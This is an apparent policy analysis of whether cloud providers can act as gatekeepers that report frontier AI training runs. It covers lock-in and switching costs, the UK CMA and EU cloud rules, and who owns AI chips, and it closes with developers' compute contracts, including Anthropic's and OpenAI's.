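The provider must also want to enforce the rule, or at least fear the consequences of not enforcing it. Legal scholars call a third party in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who may be able to prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor benefit most from it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants without legal status.

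Kraakman thought a legal duty on a gatekeeper to prevent misconduct was likely to succeed only under four conditions. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be insufficient, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to step in. The law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. The gatekeeper must also be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.

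The first two conditions probably hold for large training runs. A start-up may be unable to pay for the harm its model causes, and the provider gets its rent whether or not the developer reports the run. The difficulty of detection depends on what the provider has to find out. It can easily check billing records, but establishing the purpose of a run is much harder.

Lock-in affects oversight mainly by making other providers less attractive to a developer, since switching is costly. This matters because one provider's refusal to serve a developer prevents nothing if another takes the job. A rule that covers every provider removes those alternatives.

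Governments already use very large companies as gatekeepers. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2019) gives the examples of Facebook, which monitors app developers' privacy safeguards, and Citibank, which audits call centres for deceptive sales practices. Citibank is the call centre's customer, so it can switch to an honest competitor and lose little, whereas a cloud provider that turns a developer away loses a customer.

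Suppose an existing customer's activity starts to look like an unreported training run, and the provider must decide whether to act. The customer is worth $5 million in future profit. If the provider ignores the signs, the authority has a 10% chance of finding out. The provider would then pay a $2 million fine and might also lose other business, such as government contracts or corporate clients who care about the provider's reputation.

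| Provider | Other business at risk | Chance of losing it if found out | Expected loss from ignoring the signs | Profit from keeping the customer | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $500 million | 50% | $25.2 million | $5 million | Act |
| Small | $10 million | 50% | $0.7 million | $5 million | Ignore |
| Large, but too important to punish | $500 million | 1% | $0.7 million | $5 million | Ignore |

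Although the fine is the same in each row, the large provider acts because it has so much else to lose. The small provider has less at stake and may go along with the customer. A bigger fine would help only up to a point, since a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying.

A shortage of money makes the temptation stronger. Klemperer's *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995) describes a seller's choice between low prices that win customers for the future and high prices that exploit its current customers. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence from Chevalier and Scharfstein (1996) that supermarket chains under financial pressure raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. A cloud provider struggling to repay its loans might likewise care more about this month's rental income than about a penalty it could face in three years.

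Lock-in does harm through the $5 million in the table, which gives the provider a reason to keep a customer it suspects. In the basic model without switching costs, competition pushes the price down to cost, so a provider loses nothing by dropping a customer. Even the small provider would then act on its suspicions, because ignoring them carries an expected loss of $0.7 million and keeping the customer earns no profit. With a switching cost of $5 million, the provider can charge up to $5 million above cost, and it loses that profit if it drops the customer.

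Real providers may earn a profit even without lock-in, and when chips are scarce they can quickly rent the machines to someone else. But the new tenant would not be locked in yet and would pay less.

Lock-in makes the threat of disconnection more serious for a developer. If it loses its account, it has to pay the $5 million to move and accept a provider that is $1 million worse, even if that provider takes it at once. But the switching cost also gives the current provider a stronger reason not to disconnect the developer. A regulator could correct for this by making the provider's penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, larger than its profit from the customer.

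Concentration helps enforcement more directly than lock-in does. An authority with 20 inspectors can assign four to each of five providers, but with 100 providers each inspector has five to watch. With only five providers, the inspectors also get to know the companies and can compare their records. But a mistake at one of five equally sized providers could leave a fifth of the market unsupervised.

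Companies in a concentrated industry may also find it easier to agree on common standards, though at the risk of collusion, according to Aguirre's *On Labs and Fabs* (2024), a study of ties between companies in the AI supply chain. In Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua similarly warn that agreements on security features for AI chips could shut out new companies if the participants designed them badly.

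### Watching and cutting off through a hub

Political scientists have studied how governments exert power through companies that many others depend on. The best-known account is Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized interdependence* (2019). (The switching-cost model is by a different Farrell, the economist Joseph Farrell.) Henry Farrell and Newman observe that large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A government with authority over a hub can use it to gather information (the "panopticon effect") or to cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect").

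These roughly match the record keeper and the enforcer, two of the four roles that Heim and colleagues describe for a cloud provider. Farrell and Newman show that a government can have one power without the other. The United States and its allies could make SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers, hand over information and exclude particular users. On the internet, the United States could get information from the hub companies but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut other countries off.

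American policy on rented chips currently favours denying access over monitoring. Under the export rule on remote access, the government can deny chips to data centres that serve certain customers, but the rule doesn't require reports on training runs. The government can't use cloud providers to monitor training unless the law entitles it to the information.

A cloud provider is also a weaker hub than SWIFT. A bank that left SWIFT for a rival messaging system would have trouble reaching the banks that stayed. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that the service is worth more to each user because others use it. A developer that changes clouds loses little of this value, since its model trains just as well if every other developer uses a different cloud, though it may miss some software or find fewer engineers who know the new system. A government's power over developers therefore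 depends more on how few providers have enough chips, and on the cost of moving, than on network effects.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain an advantage over others "in a contained system". Containment matters because a government loses its leverage over participants who can easily leave the system.

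A government that makes heavy use of its power over a hub may encourage those who depend on the hub to leave. Farrell and Newman warn of the "potential overuse" of these powers and of countermeasures by targeted countries. They open with the Iran sanctions that President Trump reimposed in May 2018, many of which applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in the United States. Allies protested too, and France's finance minister complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

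In the cloud version of this argument, with the same invented numbers, ten developers could share the $50 million cost of setting up an alternative, at $5 million each. On each run, a developer would escape a $4 million burden and lose $1 million in quality, for a net gain of $3 million. New developers would recover their share after two runs. Existing customers would also have to pay $5 million to move, so they would need four runs. Lock-in delays the alternative but does not prevent it, and a heavier burden makes it worthwhile sooner.

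A developer might also join the alternative before anyone has restricted its own use of compute, because it has seen another company restricted and fears that it will be next. An authority can reduce this fear by using its powers rarely and for predictable reasons.

### When the provider has a stake in the developer

The case for using providers as gatekeepers is weakest where they profit from the conduct they are supposed to report. Suppose the large provider in the table owns 20% of the suspicious developer, and reporting the run would reduce the developer's value by $100 million. By reporting, the provider would lose $25 million ($20 million on its shares and $5 million from the customer), compared with an expected loss of $25.2 million from ignoring the signs. With a slightly larger stake, it would lose more by reporting.

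The 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have made a provider report on a foreign AI company in which it had invested. The largest American cloud providers have also invested in American AI developers. Aguirre suggests that close integration between providers and developers could make rules on reporting inputs harder to enforce, because less information is public, but that integrated companies may be better at meeting strict privacy and security standards. A provider may therefore protect its partner's model well against theft but still not report reliably on that partner to the government.

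A provider that trains its own models has a different conflict of interest, because it would be collecting information about its competitors' training runs. It might be tempted to use that information, or to treat competitors more strictly than itself. European regulators faced a comparable problem when the chip company Nvidia tried to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to Nvidia's competitors. Belfield (2023), a later paper also called *Compute and Antitrust*, recounts that the European Commission feared Arm's customers would stop sharing confidential information. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the Commission found its commitments inadequate, and Nvidia eventually abandoned the deal. A developer's fear that its secrets will reach a competitor adds to the burden b in the inequality, which gives the developer more reason to leave.

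Large providers can also influence the rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. The risk is greater when few companies understand the technology, because the regulator has to rely on them for advice. Ennis and Evans share the UK competition authority's concern that the largest cloud providers could gain significant influence over bodies that set technical standards, and think incumbents would be most likely to benefit.

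The result could also be strict rules, which a large provider might welcome if its smaller competitors can't afford to comply. If a compliance programme costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 20% for one with sales of $50 million. Microsoft's proposal to license data centres could have put smaller providers at this kind of disadvantage, whatever the company's motives. Such rules would increase concentration, which makes supervision cheaper but gives the remaining providers more influence.

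Ennis and Evans criticise EU rules on switching between clouds for treating all providers alike, and suggest considering whether to limit remedies to the largest. That may be sensible competition policy, but a similar limit in oversight rules would give developers a reason to switch, because they could avoid the checks by moving to an exempt small provider. A threshold based on the customer's compute avoids this problem better than one based on the provider's size. Small providers would have little to do unless they took on a frontier developer, in which case they would have the same duties as Amazon.

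The last row of the table concerns a provider that is too important to punish. If the government, hospitals and banks run their systems on its cloud, the government would be reluctant to revoke its licence or shut down its data centres. A large provider that knows this has no more to fear than a small one, so its size is no longer a reason to trust it.

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, doubt that ordinary enforcement worries the largest technology companies. They argue that fines alone, or cases that take years, do not restore competition. One of their examples is Meta's share price, which rose over 20% the day after US senators berated its chief executive and promised new regulation. This is weak evidence, because Meta had also just published excellent results. They also make the more general point that a company with several connected businesses can absorb a penalty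 on one of them, and this applies directly to cloud providers.

Some writers favour changing the structure of the industry. Stucke and Ezrachi say that in a competitive AI market, no company would operate on more than one layer, such as chips, cloud services and models. Aguirre suggests that separating businesses, as governments have done with electricity and railways, may be relevant for getting outsiders to report on AI developers. Belfield argues that compute suits such remedies because a regulator could split a cloud company into two with similar numbers of data centres, but could not assign talented employees to a new owner and expect them all to stay. Separation would give the provider a more independent view of the developer, but it would be a drastic step just to support a reporting rule.

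Heim and colleagues expect oversight through the cloud to have only a limited effect on competition. The duties they propose would apply only to providers with large-scale AI infrastructure, and to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They leave a full analysis of competition to others. Their argument is convincing for smaller companies. A modest burden would probably also give the covered developers little reason to leave, since a burden of $4 million would be 4% of the cost of a $100 million run.

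But a narrow rule does not reduce the conflicts of interest, because it applies mainly to the biggest developers, which are also the most likely to have a cloud provider as an investor or parent company. In those cases the authority gains little by comparing the provider's figures with the developer's, because the same people may profit from both companies. The authority would need an auditor whom neither company can dismiss, and penalties it is prepared to impose.

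## What market investigations found about leaving a cloud provider

The theoretical examples used an invented figure of $5 million for the cost of changing provider. The best evidence on how often real customers leave, and what stops them, comes from two British regulators that examined the cloud market between October 2022 and July 2025. They found that business customers hardly ever leave, and that some of the obstacles to leaving harm competition. The few companies that rent chips to train large AI models seem to change provider more readily, though the evidence on them is much more limited.

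### How the regulators investigated

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had two concerns about the cloud market, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. Providers charged customers for moving data out of their cloud (egress fees), and customers had to rework their data and applications to run them elsewhere. In October 2023 Ofcom referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can investigate a whole market without accusing any company of breaking the law.

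The CMA collected revenue figures from the providers and filled gaps with market researchers' estimates. It sent written questions to large customers, and the research firm Jigsaw interviewed others. It also obtained the providers' internal documents, such as board papers and comparisons of rivals' prices. Internal documents are valuable because companies write them to guide their own decisions rather than to persuade the regulator. But the CMA removed most of the confidential figures before publication, so outsiders can't check, for example, how many AI chips each provider had.

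### Few suppliers and very few departures

The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), a summary of the final decision, gives these market shares for 2024 as ranges. They cover the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Infrastructure services are raw processing, storage and networking. Platform services are ready-made tools for building and running applications.

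| Provider | Infrastructure services | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The three companies therefore held between 65% and 90% of infrastructure services. The CMA expected Microsoft and AWS to keep their lead.

Less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. If the rate stayed at 1%, about 90% of customers would still be with the same provider after ten years. Using several clouds at once ("multi-cloud") is more common, especially among large customers, but even they usually spend most of their cloud budget with one provider.

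A low switching rate doesn't prove that customers are locked in, because satisfied customers stay too. The CMA was also concerned because many customers thought the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits, and because Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. If customers could switch easily, high profits would normally attract rivals with lower prices.

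Barriers to entry also help explain those profits. A new infrastructure provider has to spend heavily on data centres, networks and servers, and could not recover most of the money if it failed. Larger providers also have lower average costs. The CMA treated these barriers as a separate harm to competition, which the difficulty of switching made worse. The market would therefore probably remain concentrated even if switching became free, and an authority supervising AI developers through cloud providers would still deal with only a few large companies.

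### What makes leaving hard

The CMA concluded that egress fees harm competition. They most affect small customers and those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on its cloud and stores 200 terabytes there. At an assumed fee of 5 cents per gigabyte, moving all of it out would cost $10,000, a tenth of the company's annual bill. The fees also give other providers less reason to compete for that company's business.

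Incompatible services were the other main barrier that the CMA found harmful. Each provider's databases, login systems and management tools have their own features and interfaces, so software written for one cloud may need rewriting for another. If a customer splits an application between two clouds, messages between its parts take longer to arrive. Engineers who know AWS well may know little about Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The CMA also said that providers did too little to explain how customers could work around these problems.

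The CMA found that committed-spend agreements, in their current form, did not harm competition. Under such an agreement, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a percentage discount (Kaur, 2025, *CMA inquiry group publishes provisional findings of cloud services market investigation*). These agreements are widespread and can influence where customers put their work, but the CMA found that rival providers could compete against them and still make a profit.

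The CMA had no objection to committed-spend agreements, but leaving one early can still be expensive. A developer that has promised $30 million over three years, and wants to leave after spending $10 million, may still owe some or all of the rest. A rival might cover part of the loss to win a large customer, but a small provider that attracts developers by checking them less carefully probably couldn't afford to. Committed-spend agreements might therefore help to keep a developer under supervision.

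The CMA reached a similar conclusion about cloud credits, which providers give to start-ups to spend on their services. Smaller providers may be unable to match these credits, but the CMA saw no harm at present. It warned that this could change if the credits grew.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft's software licensing harmed competition. AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers did, which made their clouds less attractive to companies that depend on Windows Server or Microsoft's databases. These prices are unlikely to affect training runs much, because AI clusters usually run on Linux, a free operating system.

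### Do AI developers behave like other customers?

The CMA treated rented AI chips, which it calls "accelerated compute", separately from ordinary cloud infrastructure. In its final decision, it said that a small number of customers, primarily model developers, used these chips, and that neither kind of service could substitute for the other. A developer can't train a large model on ordinary processors, and a shop has no reason to run its website on AI chips. The CMA's *Summary of provisional decision* had already defined the two services as separate markets.

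The market shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to which companies supply AI developers. Revenue figures often combined the two kinds of service, but the CMA understood that AI chips made up only a small part of the total. The switching rate is even less informative about developers, because the percentage for all cloud customers would hardly change if every large AI developer switched provider in the same year.

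The fullest evidence on developers is in the CMA's provisional report of January 2025, which it published for comment before making its final decision. Its findings on AI are provisional, and the information mostly dates from 2023 and 2024. The CMA found that most developers rented their chips because building a cluster was expensive and complicated, and because their needs changed quickly. It identified at least 13 that did so:

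| Providers listed | Developers |
|---|---|
| AWS and Google | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Runway |
| Google and Oracle | Character AI, Cohere |
| AWS and Microsoft | Meta |
| Microsoft and Oracle | Adept |
| Microsoft and CoreWeave | OpenAI |
| One provider | EleutherAI, Midjourney, Mistral, MosaicML, Stability AI |

Eight of the 13 had used two providers. The CMA notes that some had switched and others used both at once. Their engineers therefore had experience of two clouds, which should make a later move easier.

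But the list can't provide a switching rate to compare with the 1%, because it combines relationships from several years. The CMA called it illustrative and based it largely on company announcements and news reports. It doesn't show how many chips a developer rented from each provider, so a second cloud might have supplied half of them or only enough for a small experiment.

The CMA cited a news report that Microsoft had made a deal with CoreWeave, a smaller cloud that specialises in AI chips, to meet OpenAI's demand. If CoreWeave had checked only its direct customer, it would have checked Microsoft rather than OpenAI. A know-your-customer rule would therefore also need to cover subcontracting. Otherwise, a developer's work could move to a new provider without the developer changing its contracted supplier.

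Prices also suggest that large developers can switch providers. The largest developers often got substantial discounts, and one provider considered in internal documents when to match competitors' offers. Another expected its average price for AI chips to fall because of the deals it was pursuing. Providers would have less need to lower prices if their customers couldn't leave. But they may have been competing mostly for new clusters, since developers have the most choice before they sign a contract.

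Developers buy computing power in three ways: on demand at the standard rate, through a supply agreement (usually one to three years) at a reduced rate, or through a partnership with a cloud provider. In a partnership, the developer typically gets cheaper or preferential access to chips and gives the provider preferential or exclusive access to its models. A developer paying on demand can leave at once, while one in a partnership may first have to renegotiate much of its business.

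The CMA found that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers were widespread, and thought they could harm competition if they stopped developers from choosing other clouds. One provider told the CMA that partnerships gave no advantage in buying compute because developers had so many other sources, while another thought close ties would be necessary for developing large models.

There was a similar disagreement about whether software ties customers to a provider. AWS, Microsoft and Google pointed to Kubernetes, a free program that starts and manages software across many machines and works on all their clouds. The CMA was less reassured, because customers often use Kubernetes inside a provider's own management system, which may tie them to that provider. Smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda also offered machines with little or no management software, which the CMA thought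 particularly attractive to start-ups with the expertise to manage the machines themselves. A developer that works this way should have less to rewrite when it moves.

Egress fees add very little to the cost of moving a training run. Arcee's 17 trillion tokens of training data take up about 68 terabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. Moving them at 5 cents per gigabyte would cost $3,400, and the project's budget was about $20 million. A developer with 10,000 terabytes of images and video would pay $500,000, which is still a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

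A shortage of chips may do more than the difficulty of switching to keep developers with their current provider. Demand exceeded supply at the time, and the specialised clouds had far less capacity than AWS, Microsoft or Google. The CMA cites an estimate that building a model without state-of-the-art chips would be at least 33 times more expensive. If that is even roughly right, a careless provider with old chips would attract few frontier developers, even if moving there were easy. This effect comes from concentrated supply, so it weakens as smaller clouds obtain more of the best chips.

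### Rules that make leaving cheaper

The EU has gone furthest in law. Its Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, bans obstacles to switching between cloud providers. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than its own costs for the switch. From that date, it may charge nothing for switching. The provider can require at most two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Providers may still charge customers who keep using two clouds for data transfers, but only at cost.

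The Act leaves two gaps that matter for AI developers. It doesn't forbid penalties for ending a contract early, though the provider must disclose them before the customer signs. And as adopted in 2023, its ban on switching charges doesn't cover services built mainly for one customer and not offered more widely. A supercomputer in Europe like the one Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa might qualify for that exemption.

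Britain has relied on persuasion. In its final decision the CMA's inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose to accept voluntary changes instead and review them after six months. The CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026) lists what the two companies promised:

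| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Time to move data out free of charge when switching | 180 days, up from 60 | 180 days, up from 90 |
| Transfers while using several clouds | At cost, now including its premium network from UK data centres | At cost, as a contractual right |
| Direct links to other clouds | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 | Google first, Microsoft by summer 2026, with some free use |
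| Requests from rival clouds for better compatibility | New process within six months | Existing process |

Customers qualify for free transfers even if they move only one service. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* notes that the companies' commitments are non-binding, and Simon Hansford of the rival provider Civo told The Stack (*AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*) that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. But AWS and Microsoft agreed to write the fee rules into UK customers' contracts, so a customer could rely on them even if the CMA could not.

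*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the October review, the companies had dropped their fees for customers who switch providers and begun linking their data centres to rivals'. The CMA still wanted it to be easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them. It plans another update in spring 2027, and a full investigation remains possible (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). In November, the CMA sent out a questionnaire on login management, Kubernetes and the ease of switching, with answers due by 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

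No published figures yet show whether more customers are leaving. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and would rather tackle the way large providers bundle their products. The CMA's findings partly support this view, since free transfers don't fix incompatible software or missing skills. AI may help more with those problems. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching somewhat, and companies that build such agents are well placed to use them when they switch providers themselves.

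The European Commission may impose further duties on the two largest providers, AWS and Azure. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The term refers to powerful companies that businesses need in order to reach customers, not to companies that police those customers. According to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, a Chinese news report, the Commission cited lock-in and high switching costs, and said that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in companies' choice of cloud.

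A year earlier the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in that choice. The market may have changed in between, but both statements mainly concern businesses that want to use AI models, rather than the companies that train them. Hale (2026) reported in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* that the designation was still only a possibility in early December. If the Commission confirms it, the companies will have six months to comply.

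### Does cheaper switching weaken oversight?

For now, cheaper switching between cloud providers would weaken almost no oversight, because providers have no duty to report large training runs. If they get one, cheaper switching will matter only if the duty does not cover some providers.

In the earlier example, an existing customer accepted a $4 million burden because leaving would cost $6 million, including $5 million for the move itself. Removing egress fees of a few thousand dollars, or even $500,000, would not change its decision. If common standards and coding agents halved the cost of moving to $2.5 million, leaving would cost $3.5 million and the customer would leave. Progress on compatibility could therefore weaken a patchy oversight rule much more than abolishing egress fees would.

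The British commitments could add to this problem because only Microsoft and AWS made them. They make it cheaper to leave either company's cloud, but don't require smaller providers to make switching back equally cheap. If Britain one day required training reports from large providers and exempted small ones, the commitments would make it slightly easier for a developer to move to a provider that doesn't have to report. The Data Act's switching rules cover small providers too, so they also help a developer move from a careless provider to a strict one.

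Neither the British contract terms nor the EU's Data Act covers most frontier developers. The British terms are for UK customers, and some of Microsoft's apply only to data centres in the UK. The Data Act covers customers in the EU, such as the French developer Mistral. An American company training a model in Iowa would gain little unless its provider offered the same terms worldwide, as AWS has done for some of its changes.

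Direct links between clouds could also make it quicker to split a training run between providers to stay under a threshold. Egress fees are too small to prevent this, so an authority would have to add up each developer's usage across providers.

The new switching procedures might help regulators track the compute use of developers that change providers. A customer who wants free transfers has to tell its provider that it is leaving, and under the Data Act the provider can ask for up to two months' notice. A regulator could require providers to pass on these notices from their largest AI customers, then ask the new provider to continue counting each customer's compute use. A developer determined to hide could pay the egress fee instead of claiming the free transfer, but its old provider would still notice when it stopped renting thousands of chips.

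In the longer term, cheaper switching may increase the number of providers an authority has to supervise. The CMA hopes it will help smaller clouds grow, although the cost of building data centres will limit how many can compete for frontier training runs. Keeping customers locked in to limit the number of providers would be expensive. The CMA calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, nearly all of it paid by businesses and public bodies that will never train a frontier model.

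## Who owns the chips and what ties developers to their suppliers

Of five leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use chips their parent companies own. If outside suppliers had to check their customers, the checks would therefore cover only about half of the compute these five use. Contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars tie OpenAI and Anthropic to their suppliers far more tightly than the cost of moving data does. But as far as the published terms show, Anthropic's largest contracts commit it to paying its suppliers and leave it free to choose which supplier's compute it uses to train a particular model.

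### Who owns the chips

The best public estimates of who owns AI chips come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the dataset behind it, both by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. To compare different chips, Epoch divides each one's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 and calls the result "H100-equivalents". Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

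Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest American owners of data centres, are often called hyperscalers. By Epoch AI's count, the five owned 71% of the world's tracked AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, around a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

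Companies rarely say how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers mainly from chip makers' sales. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against what they spend on buildings and equipment. It assigns Google and Amazon the chips they design for themselves. It then runs a simulation that varies the uncertain inputs thousands of times to produce a middle estimate and a range. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, the range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

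The 71% includes chips that the owners use themselves, so it is not a share of the cloud market. Meta, for example, had no cloud business when Epoch AI made the estimate. Google said about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud division in 2025. That half includes compute for Google's own Gemini models, which it sells to businesses. The other half went to research and to products such as search and advertising. Epoch says it is quite unclear whether hyperscalers use more of their chips for cloud customers, their own AI labs or their own products.

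A company's cloud business can also be larger than its chip ownership suggests. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller clouds and then rents them to its own customers. One of those clouds, CoreWeave, got 45% of its revenue in early 2026 from a single customer, and Epoch is almost certain that customer was Microsoft.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 across research, training, and running models for users.

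| Developer | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly parent company's |

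The middle estimates add up to 6.13 million, of which OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.93 million, or 48%. Customer checks by outside suppliers would miss most of the other 52%, because DeepMind doesn't rent its chips from another company.

The 48% figure is uncertain. It would be 30% if OpenAI and Anthropic were at the bottom of their ranges and the other three were at the top, and 64% in the opposite case. Neither extreme is likely, since all five estimates would have to be badly wrong in a particular direction.

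Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that some of the estimates rest on much stronger evidence than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, which Epoch converted into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch estimated that Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation and that DeepMind used 46% of them, but it admits that this share involves "significant guesswork".

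The estimates also don't show how much compute each developer used for training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five developers probably use less than half of the world's working AI chips. The CMA found that smaller developers mostly rent compute, so customer checks might cover a larger share of these developers.

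The split between renters and owners has shifted since December 2025. SpaceXAI has rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. That deal alone would have raised the renters' share from 48% to 53%. Meta has also begun renting, with contracts reported at $14.2 billion from CoreWeave, $10 billion from Google and $3 billion from Nebius, a smaller cloud. These suppliers could check the chips Meta rents from them, but not the ones it owns.

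### The renters' contracts

OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. It also has a contract with the chip company Cerebras, and in November it signed a six-year deal with TensorWave, a smaller cloud provider, for 457 megawatts of AMD chips, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI's computing contracts are worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein reported in a Chinese news item, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). They usually run for five to eight years. OpenAI pays as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so delays or cancelled projects would reduce the bill. Its agreement with CoreWeave is worth up to $22.4 billion, but none of that is guaranteed.

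It is hard to tell how firmly these contracts bind OpenAI. The investor newsletter AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's $730 billion in contracts (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI*, 2026).

Much more is public about Anthropic, because it had to describe its main contracts when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments from the amended filing of 2 November. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic could get out of them.

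| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any part of the capacity it fails to deliver |
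| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three minimums even if it doesn't use the chips. Spread evenly over each contract, they come to about $34 billion a year. If Congress required Amazon to report large training runs, Amazon would presumably not breach its contract by obeying, so Anthropic could not cancel because of the new law. Leaving one supplier completely would cost Anthropic billions, whereas in the earlier example a moving cost of $5 million was enough to keep a developer from escaping a $4 million burden.

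But these minimums don't prevent Anthropic from moving a single training run. Its minimum with Amazon averages $11 billion a year, and a $100 million run is less than 1% of that. Anthropic could train the model on Google's chips and use the spare capacity at Amazon to answer users' questions. Its software already assigns work to suppliers based on price and performance. If one of its suppliers checked less carefully than the others, the contracts would not stop Anthropic from sending a run there. They would do more to discourage it from using a supplier it had no contract with, because it would be paying for extra chips while some it had already committed to pay for might sit idle.

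Long contracts can also make a supplier less willing to cut off a developer. If Amazon cut off Anthropic on suspicion alone, it might commit a breach that would free Anthropic from its remaining payments. A supplier would be much safer acting on a formal order from an authority. A law that expects suppliers to withhold compute should therefore protect them from breach-of-contract claims when they do.

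Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion by the amendment of 10 November, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). AIStockWire reports that about half, $451.2 billion, is rent on signed leases that had not yet begun. These leases could complicate customer checks, because a company that leases out a building or racks of chips may not count as a cloud provider.

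Some of the leases belong to a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes it as an effort to rely less on suppliers that are also competitors. Partners find the sites and the power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The partners could still say who their tenant was and how much power it used. But if Anthropic runs all the software itself, it may be the only company with detailed records of each job.

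### What it costs to move a training run

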